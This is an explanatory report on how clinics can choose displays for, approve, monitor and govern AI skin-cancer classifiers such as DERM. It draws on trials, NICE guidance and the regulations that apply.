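In the closest test of different score formats, Cao, Liu and Huang (*Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, 2024) asked 50 people without dermatology training to classify 15 skin images, first alone and then with a network that was right on 12. One group saw no confidence score, one saw the raw percentage, one saw a recalibrated percentage, and one saw the recalibrated confidence as a frequency (cases out of 100). Only people in the frequency group were more likely to switch to the network's answer when its confidence was higher.

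None of the formats protected people from wrong advice. When people had initially disagreed with the network and it was wrong, they switched to its answer in 44% of cases with no confidence displayed and 57% with frequencies. There were only 86 such cases across all four groups, so the differences between groups could be due to chance. The frequency message was also confusing. For a confidence of 72%, it said that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar lesions benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign, instead of simply that 72 of the 100 would be benign.

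In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or high levels of uncertainty information. They concluded that a moderate amount best supported appropriate reliance. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no clearly defined best way to act on such a set. A dermatologist can compare a calibrated melanoma probability directly with the biopsy threshold, but the set "melanoma or nevus" could mean a melanoma risk of 5% or 50%.

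*Human-AI Uncertainty Callibration for Improved Skin Lesion Segmentation*, a planned trial by the Copenhagen Academy for Medical Education and Simulation, should provide more direct evidence. It will randomise 50 dermatologists to see the most likely diagnosis with either a standard uncertainty percentage or one adapted to their own earlier answers. Both groups will see a percentage, so the trial will not compare showing one with showing none. It is registered as not yet enrolling.

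### What to display

The main number should be the melanoma probability after local recalibration, because a raw score has no fixed relation to risk. The clinic can present this probability as a count from earlier patients. With PROVE-AI's results, the message for a low-scoring lesion would be "3 of 193 lesions in this score range were melanomas", with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 4.5%. The count also shows how much data supports the probability. The evidence for using frequencies comes mainly from laypeople, so the clinic should check that its dermatologists interpret the message correctly.

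The biopsy threshold should appear beside the probability. Otherwise, a dermatologist may dismiss a risk of 8% as low even though it is above the clinic's threshold of 5%. The threshold also shows how the clinic weighs harms, whereas with reward training that weighing is built into the percentages and can't be seen. If the classifier distinguishes several diseases, the display should list their probabilities instead of only the top diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues found that such lists helped clinicians more than a display of similar images with known diagnoses.

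For patients unlike those in the local test, the display should warn that the classifier has no reliable probability. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that 90% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed rated knowing an AI tool's limitations as essential or highly important for trusting it. At a clinic with PROVE-AI's data, this warning would appear for every patient with skin type V or VI.

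The case for adding explanations is weaker. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that explained its diagnoses than with one that didn't. But *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit in data from another experiment with dermatologists. A clinic can leave explanations out until it has tested them on its own cases.

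### Recording a judgement first

The dermatologist should record a diagnosis and a probability before seeing the score. Cao and colleagues cite earlier research in which delaying the AI's suggestion reduced reliance on wrong advice. In PROVE-AI and the studies by Küper, Barata and Cao, everyone gave their own answer first, so they can't show how much the order matters. The clinic can also use the recorded first answers to measure how accurate its dermatologists are without the classifier.

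The disadvantage is that people become attached to their first answer. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets, two of them on skin cancer diagnosis by dermatologists. People whose first answer disagreed with correct AI advice adopted the advice in only 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer in 80% of cases.

Berger and colleagues instead propose that one person and the AI judge each case separately and that, if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. Overall accuracy was 4.5 points higher than when one person received the AI's advice.

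However, the researchers simulated this procedure by recombining existing answers, and it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of the improvement may come from consulting two people instead of one. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did 12 points worse than ordinary advice because the second person often made the same mistake. Based on the pooled figures, it does better than ordinary advice only if the AI is right in more than about 53% of cases. A classifier can meet that condition overall but not for melanomas, as in the smartphone test, where the network recognised only 41% of them.

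A clinic could limit the extra work by asking for a second opinion only when the dermatologist's biopsy decision differs from the classifier's. In PROVE-AI, dermatologists would still have disagreed with ADAE's threshold on 66 of 603 lesions after seeing its scores. ADAE had flagged 24 lesions that the dermatologists would not have biopsied, and second opinions on those could have caught three of the four missed melanomas. The second dermatologist should be experienced, since Berger and colleagues found that a weak second reader made the procedure less accurate than ordinary AI advice.

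## Approving the system for one clinic and monitoring it

After a clinic has chosen its thresholds, referral rule and display, it still has to decide when the classifier may influence care and how to detect if the classifier gets worse. Both tasks are difficult because melanomas are rare and the missed ones take the longest to discover.

### Before a doctor sees any scores

The clinic first writes down which patients and lesions the classifier is for. DERM, the Skin Analytics classifier, is for adults with lesions small enough to fit under the dermatoscope. Its intended use excludes open ulcers, lesions on nails, mucosa, palms or soles, and lesions obscured by hair, tattoos or scars. *Response* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), a reply to critics of the group's earlier paper, lists why 3,575 of 14,500 cases at two hospital trusts had no DERM assessment, including 786 lesions that were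 too large, 693 that were open or ulcerated, and 498 cases with network or image problems. These patients still need a dermatologist, so the clinic must keep appointments for about a quarter of its referrals however accurate the classifier is.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the classifier scores every eligible lesion as patients arrive, but nobody treating them sees the result. The trial also checks the photography, the upload and the matching of results to patients, which a test on stored images does not. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports that 208 of 1,230 lesions (17%) at a hospital in north-west England had images that DERM couldn't analyse. Those lesions created extra work that a test on usable photographs would not have revealed.

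The clinic should set its pass and stop criteria before it sees any results. If the system found 57 of 60 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 86% to 98%, enough to rule out a sensitivity of 85% or less. But a clinic with 20 melanomas a year would need three years to see 60. It can instead test sensitivity on stored photographs of past melanomas, provided it took them with its current camera. It can then use the silent trial mainly to measure failed images, false alarms among ordinary moles and the share of lesions flagged. Reasons to stop could include an untested software version, a sudden rise in unusable images or too many missed melanomas.

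### Starting with a dermatologist's review

After a successful silent trial, the clinic can start using the classifier while a dermatologist still reviews every lesion, including those the classifier would release. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that hospitals consider this "second read" when they introduce DERM. It says they can move to autonomous use once there is local confidence, but doesn't define what that means.

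A clinic can use its own release limit to decide how many lesions to review before it stops routine review. With a limit of 1.05%, the hypothetical clinic would need to review about 360 lesions marked for release if none is a melanoma, or about 540 if one is. It should then stop routine review only for the kinds of lesion it has tested, and keep reviewing a random sample of those.

The manufacturer's suggested standard relies less on local data. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, co-written by Skin Analytics staff, gives the example of meeting the sensitivity targets for at least six months at two or more sites. ADAE's specificity ranged from 33% to 80% across seven German hospitals, so results from two other hospitals are useful but can't replace a local test.

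The review can also deteriorate. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments and technologies to use, suggests in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) that Skin Analytics track how often doctors disagree with DERM. The aim is to detect automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer without checking it. A falling rate of disagreement could mean that the classifier has improved or that doctors have stopped checking its answers. The clinic can tell these apart by having reviewers judge some lesions before they see DERM's answer.

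### What the clinic can monitor at once

Some problems show up within days or weeks. The clinic can track the share of unusable images, the distribution of scores, and the shares of lesions flagged and referred without waiting for diagnoses. Suppose the classifier normally flags 10% of lesions, and a new camera raises this to 15%. Among 300 lesions, the clinic would expect 30 flags before the change and 45 after it. If it investigates whenever it sees 41 or more, it has about a three in four chance of noticing the change and about a 2% chance of a false alarm. A clinic with 1,000 lesions a year would see 300 in less than four months.

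Missed melanomas barely change the share of lesions that the classifier flags. If sensitivity falls from 95% to 85% at a clinic that examines 1,000 lesions a year, 20 of them melanomas, the classifier flags two fewer lesions, which lowers the share by 0.2 percentage points. A stable share is therefore no evidence that the classifier still finds melanomas. The share can also change without any loss of accuracy, for example because local doctors have started to refer different patients.

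Some methods estimate accuracy from the scores alone. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift*, tested several of them on a network for distinguishing 114 skin diseases. Its accuracy was 37% on photographs from one online atlas and 51% on those from another. The estimates for the second atlas were off by 1 to 45 percentage points, depending on the method. Temperature scaling reduced the errors to between 1 and 9 points, but the method that had been the most accurate became the least accurate. A clinic can't know in advance which estimate to trust, and overall accuracy doesn't show how many melanomas the classifier misses.

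Pathology results for biopsied lesions arrive within weeks. They show how many flagged lesions are melanomas and whether the high scores are calibrated. The clinic has to wait for follow-up to check the low scores.

Waiting for diagnoses can also distort the results. A dermatologist can call a mole benign on the day of the visit, but confirming a melanoma requires a biopsy and a report, so recent months seem to have fewer melanomas than they actually do. The clinic should group lesions by the date of the photograph, report how many diagnoses are pending, and calculate accuracy only for months in which nearly all lesions have a diagnosis.

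### How long it takes to notice a fall in sensitivity

A clinic with 20 melanomas a year expects its classifier to miss one a year at a sensitivity of 95% and three a year at 85%. Chance can easily hide that difference. If the classifier misses each melanoma with probability m, the probability that it misses at least k out of n is

1 − Σ C(n, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where i runs from 0 to k − 1, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i melanomas from n. The table uses the lowest alarm level that keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%:

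| Years of data | Melanomas | Alarm if the classifier misses at least | Chance of a false alarm at 95% sensitivity | Chance of an alarm at 85% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 35% |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 4.8% | 74% |
| 3 | 60 | 7 | 3.0% | 82% |
| 4 | 80 | 8 | 4.7% | 93% |

The clinic needs about three years for an 80% chance of noticing that the classifier is missing too many melanomas. By then, it will have missed about nine instead of three. This assumes that the clinic learns of every missed melanoma immediately, so the real delay is longer. Checking at the end of each year could reveal the problem sooner, but each extra check raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

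Setting the alarm at three missed melanomas in the first year would raise the chance of noticing the drop in sensitivity from 35% to 60%, and the chance of a false alarm to 7.5%. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a closer look at the images. Clinics can also pool their results. Ten clinics of this size would collect 60 melanomas in less than four months, soon enough to catch a faulty software version. But if a new camera lowered sensitivity at only one clinic, pooled sensitivity would fall by just one percentage point.

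### Checking the lesions the classifier released

A clinic that monitors only biopsied lesions can miss a large fall in the classifier's sensitivity. If doctors biopsy only the lesions it flags, verification bias makes its sensitivity appear to be 100% whether it is really 95% or 50%. The number of melanomas found each year doesn't help much either, because a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% lowers it only from 19 to 17 on average, while chance alone could produce anything from about 11 to 28.

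Random review of released lesions avoids this problem but finds few melanomas. The invented clinic releases 900 lesions, of which two are melanomas. If a dermatologist re-examines 90 of them at random, the sample has only a 19% chance of including either melanoma. Re-examining the 100 released lesions with a score of 1% is more productive, because one of the two melanomas is among them. But the clinic also needs a random sample of the 800 lowest-scoring lesions, since a shortcut such as a ruler in the picture can give a melanoma a very low score. It must then weight the two samples to estimate the total number of missed melanomas.

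A reviewer who sees only the photograph may make the same mistake as the classifier. Some of the sampled patients should therefore come back in person, preferably after a few months, when a melanoma is more likely to have changed.

The clinic should also search for released patients who return with the same lesion. The two-trust DERM study counted a cancer as missed if the patient returned within six months, and found none for either version it tested. But some patients return later or go to another hospital. Linking the list of released patients to a cancer registry can find those cases. NICE names England's National Cancer Registration and Analysis Service as a possible source.

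A registry match doesn't prove that the classifier made a mistake. The melanoma may be on another part of the body or have developed after the visit. In the DERM study, three dermatologists and an AI expert reviewed such cases and judged whether the cancer was probably present in the first photograph. Reviewers who know the outcome tend to see more warning signs, so a clinic could mix these photographs with others of lesions that stayed benign.

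According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), DERM's manufacturer, Skin Analytics, offers a discount to hospitals that share the biopsy results of lesions DERM assessed. These results help to measure false alarms, but they don't cover released lesions that nobody biopsied.

### New cameras, software versions and thresholds

A clinic's imaging equipment can change without anyone planning it. At the two trusts, a routine audit found that staff had taken a small number of images with an unapproved dermatoscope that lacked polarisation. The clinic should record the device and settings with every photograph and reject images from equipment it hasn't tested. Before replacing a camera, it should photograph the same lesions with both the old and new ones. A phone's software update can also change how the phone processes images, so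 the clinic should run at least a brief version of this test after each update.

A new version of the classifier needs new evidence. When Skin Analytics replaced one version of DERM with another in April 2022, the number of melanomas available for estimating sensitivity fell from 173 to 76. NICE describes DERM as an algorithm that doesn't update itself, and wants reports to state which version was tested and how the company will monitor later updates.

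To compare two versions of the software, a clinic can run both on the same stored images and review the lesions where their decisions differ. If they disagree on 40 of 1,000 lesions, only those 40 can change the number of missed melanomas or false alarms. The clinic also has to check its recalibration formula, because a formula fitted to the old version's scores may give wrong probabilities with the new one. To detect software changes, it can rerun a small fixed set of images every week and check whether the scores have changed.

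Because the threshold reflects a value judgement, neither the manufacturer nor an individual doctor should change it alone. A named group that includes a senior dermatologist should approve each change, after calculating how many past melanomas and other lesions it would have moved across the threshold. The clinic should log the date and reason for each change.

The same group should control what happens after each diagnosis the software suggests, because moving one diagnosis to a slower queue can delay as many cancers as raising a threshold. In the north-west England study, DERM labelled an invasive melanoma as an actinic keratosis. That label still led to a clinic appointment, but at a hospital that treats actinic keratoses as non-urgent, the patient might have waited months.

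### What the evidence on DERM shows

The largest published body of evidence on DERM in use comes partly from its manufacturer, Skin Analytics, which employed three of the six people who wrote the two-trust study. DERM's measured sensitivity met the study's targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma. A dermatologist working with the company reviewed every case that DERM marked for discharge, and these reviews show how many cancers the software would have discharged on its own.

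The table compares this with the north-west England study, which hospital staff wrote without company authors:

| Study | Cases marked for discharge | Skin cancers among those the reviewer sent on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trusts, older version | 1,561 | 12 | 0.8% |
| Two trusts, newer version | 1,783 | 0 | 0% |
| Hospital in north-west England | 311 | 4 | 1.3% |

The four cancers in the last row were one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas, so none was a melanoma. The 95% interval for that hospital's share is 0.5% to 3.3%. The hospital's published sensitivity of 95.3% comes only from biopsied lesions, so it doesn't measure how many cancers remained among patients whom both DERM and the reviewer released.

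The zero in the second row may be too optimistic. In a commentary on the two-trust study, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) noted that recorded skin cancers fell from 15.9% of cases with the older version to 8.0% with the newer one in Birmingham, and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk. The update could not have changed how many patients had cancer, and they suspected that many diagnoses from the later period were still pending. They also noted that the specificity for benign lesions left out atypical nevi, of which the newer version cleared only 78 of 193 (40%) in Birmingham.

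Thomas and colleagues replied that they had not counted pending cases as benign, but they agreed that incomplete results could bias the accuracy estimates, especially in the second period, and that more missed cancers might emerge. They cited the older version's high sensitivity as reassurance, but this is of limited help because the two versions' decisions differ and the older one flagged many more lesions.

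The company's larger dataset has a similar gap. It covers 85,955 lesions from April 2020 to November 2023 and shows a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma. But NICE explains that only 27,747 of these lesions had been assessed in hospital by a recent version of the system and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity.

Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists. In the first, sensitivity for skin cancer was 94.0% for DERM and 97.0% for dermatologists working from photographs, with almost equal specificity. In the second, sensitivity was 96.0% for DERM and 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patients, but specificity was 45.0% for DERM and 77.4% for the dermatologists. The intervals for sensitivity overlapped in both studies. From this, NICE's committee concluded that there was no evidence that DERM is less sensitive, but noted that neither study had tested for equivalence.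 The lower end of DERM's interval in the first study was 84.7%, so DERM could still be much less sensitive than dermatologists.

In an independent review, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) combined published studies of DERM and found a sensitivity of 96.1% for any skin cancer (interval 95.4% to 96.8%) and a specificity of 65.4%. They called its accuracy promising in selected patients but its effect on care uncertain. The combined studies include the one from the two trusts, so the narrow interval for sensitivity doesn't allow for missing diagnoses or for differences between hospitals.

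### Should software discharge patients without a dermatologist?

One argument for autonomous discharge is the shortage of dermatologists. NICE counts 1.2 million referrals a year to British dermatology services. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. A 2021 report found 659 consultant dermatologists in England and 159 vacant full-time posts. As a result, patients with painful skin diseases such as psoriasis wait longer, and so do some patients with cancer. Having a dermatologist review every discharge would use up part of the time the software was meant to save.

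The reviews can also lead to many unnecessary appointments. At the two trusts, the reviewers sent on 734 of the 1,783 patients that the newer version of DERM had marked for discharge, and the study recorded no cancer among them. Dermatologists also miss cancers, so a fair comparison would measure the system against their actual performance.

However, human review does find additional cancers. The assessment group that advised NICE estimated that if DERM alone detects 95% of cancers, adding a human review would raise this to about 98%. Out of 1,000 patients with cancer, the number missed would fall from 50 to about 20. NICE lists the company's second read at £17 per case. At that price, the north-west England hospital's 311 reviews would have cost about £1,300 for each cancer found, not counting the extra appointments.

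The savings are uncertain. Walton and colleagues estimate that DERM could discharge around half of all patients without a dermatologist, while NHS England expects around 30%. In the north-west England study, the 311 cases marked for discharge made up 25% of the lesions. Clinical experts told NICE that many patients might simply move from the urgent queue to the routine one, because a person whose rash isn't cancer still needs a diagnosis. The lay members of NICE's committee also preferred an examination in person, and Walton and colleagues found substantial resistance among patients and clinicians to using AI without a dermatologist's assessment.

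Most of the cancers the reviewers found were probably not melanomas, which supports letting the system discharge patients on its own when their lesions belong to a well-tested group. But errors in that group are hard to detect once the reviewers stop checking it. A hospital that can't follow up discharged patients or link them to a registry can't tell whether discharge remains safe, and should keep the reviewers' second read.

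### What the rules require

NICE's draft guidance of August 2024, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, called for more research before the health service used DERM or Moleanalyzer-Pro. The final guidance of May 2025 allows the health service to use DERM for three years while its manufacturer collects evidence. It leaves out Moleanalyzer-Pro because that system isn't intended for triaging urgent referrals. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

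NICE's guidance calls for a professional to review every patient with black or brown skin and for regular monitoring of DERM's performance. Additional safeguards, such as a second read for other patients, apply "when necessary". The data to collect include accuracy, skin type, disagreements and the number of patients discharged, but not calibration. NICE sets no minimum number of local melanomas. According to its list of updates, in March 2026 NICE changed the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists working from photographs from essential evidence to supporting evidence.

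The company is responsible for collecting the evidence. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* says that hospitals can choose whether to take part and can consider NICE's safety measures locally. A hospital that follows this advice could introduce autonomous discharge without measuring its own miss rate. NHS England, however, recommends that hospitals collect data together with the company.

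The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before sale. In January 2024, it authorised DermaSensor, which analyses how skin scatters light and doesn't use photographs, for doctors who aren't dermatologists. The FDA required the manufacturer to test the device further in patient groups that earlier studies had barely covered. For software, a manufacturer can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, their risks and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The clinic should ask for the plan, because an authorised update may never have been tested on patients like its own.

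British and American regulators require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. But as the two-trust study noted in 2023, the regulators don't specify which data to collect, how often, or how to analyse them.

In the European Union, device law likewise makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including a monitoring system under Article 72. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes using this system to track changes in images and scores, calibration, missed diagnoses and how often doctors overrule the software, though the law itself does not give this list. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Under the original proposal, the later date was for AI in regulated products, which include medical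 devices.

Until then, much depends on the hospital's contract with the manufacturer. It should give the hospital access to the raw scores, notice of every software change, and the right to refuse an update until the hospital has tested it. It should also state clearly who follows up patients sent home on the basis of the software's result.
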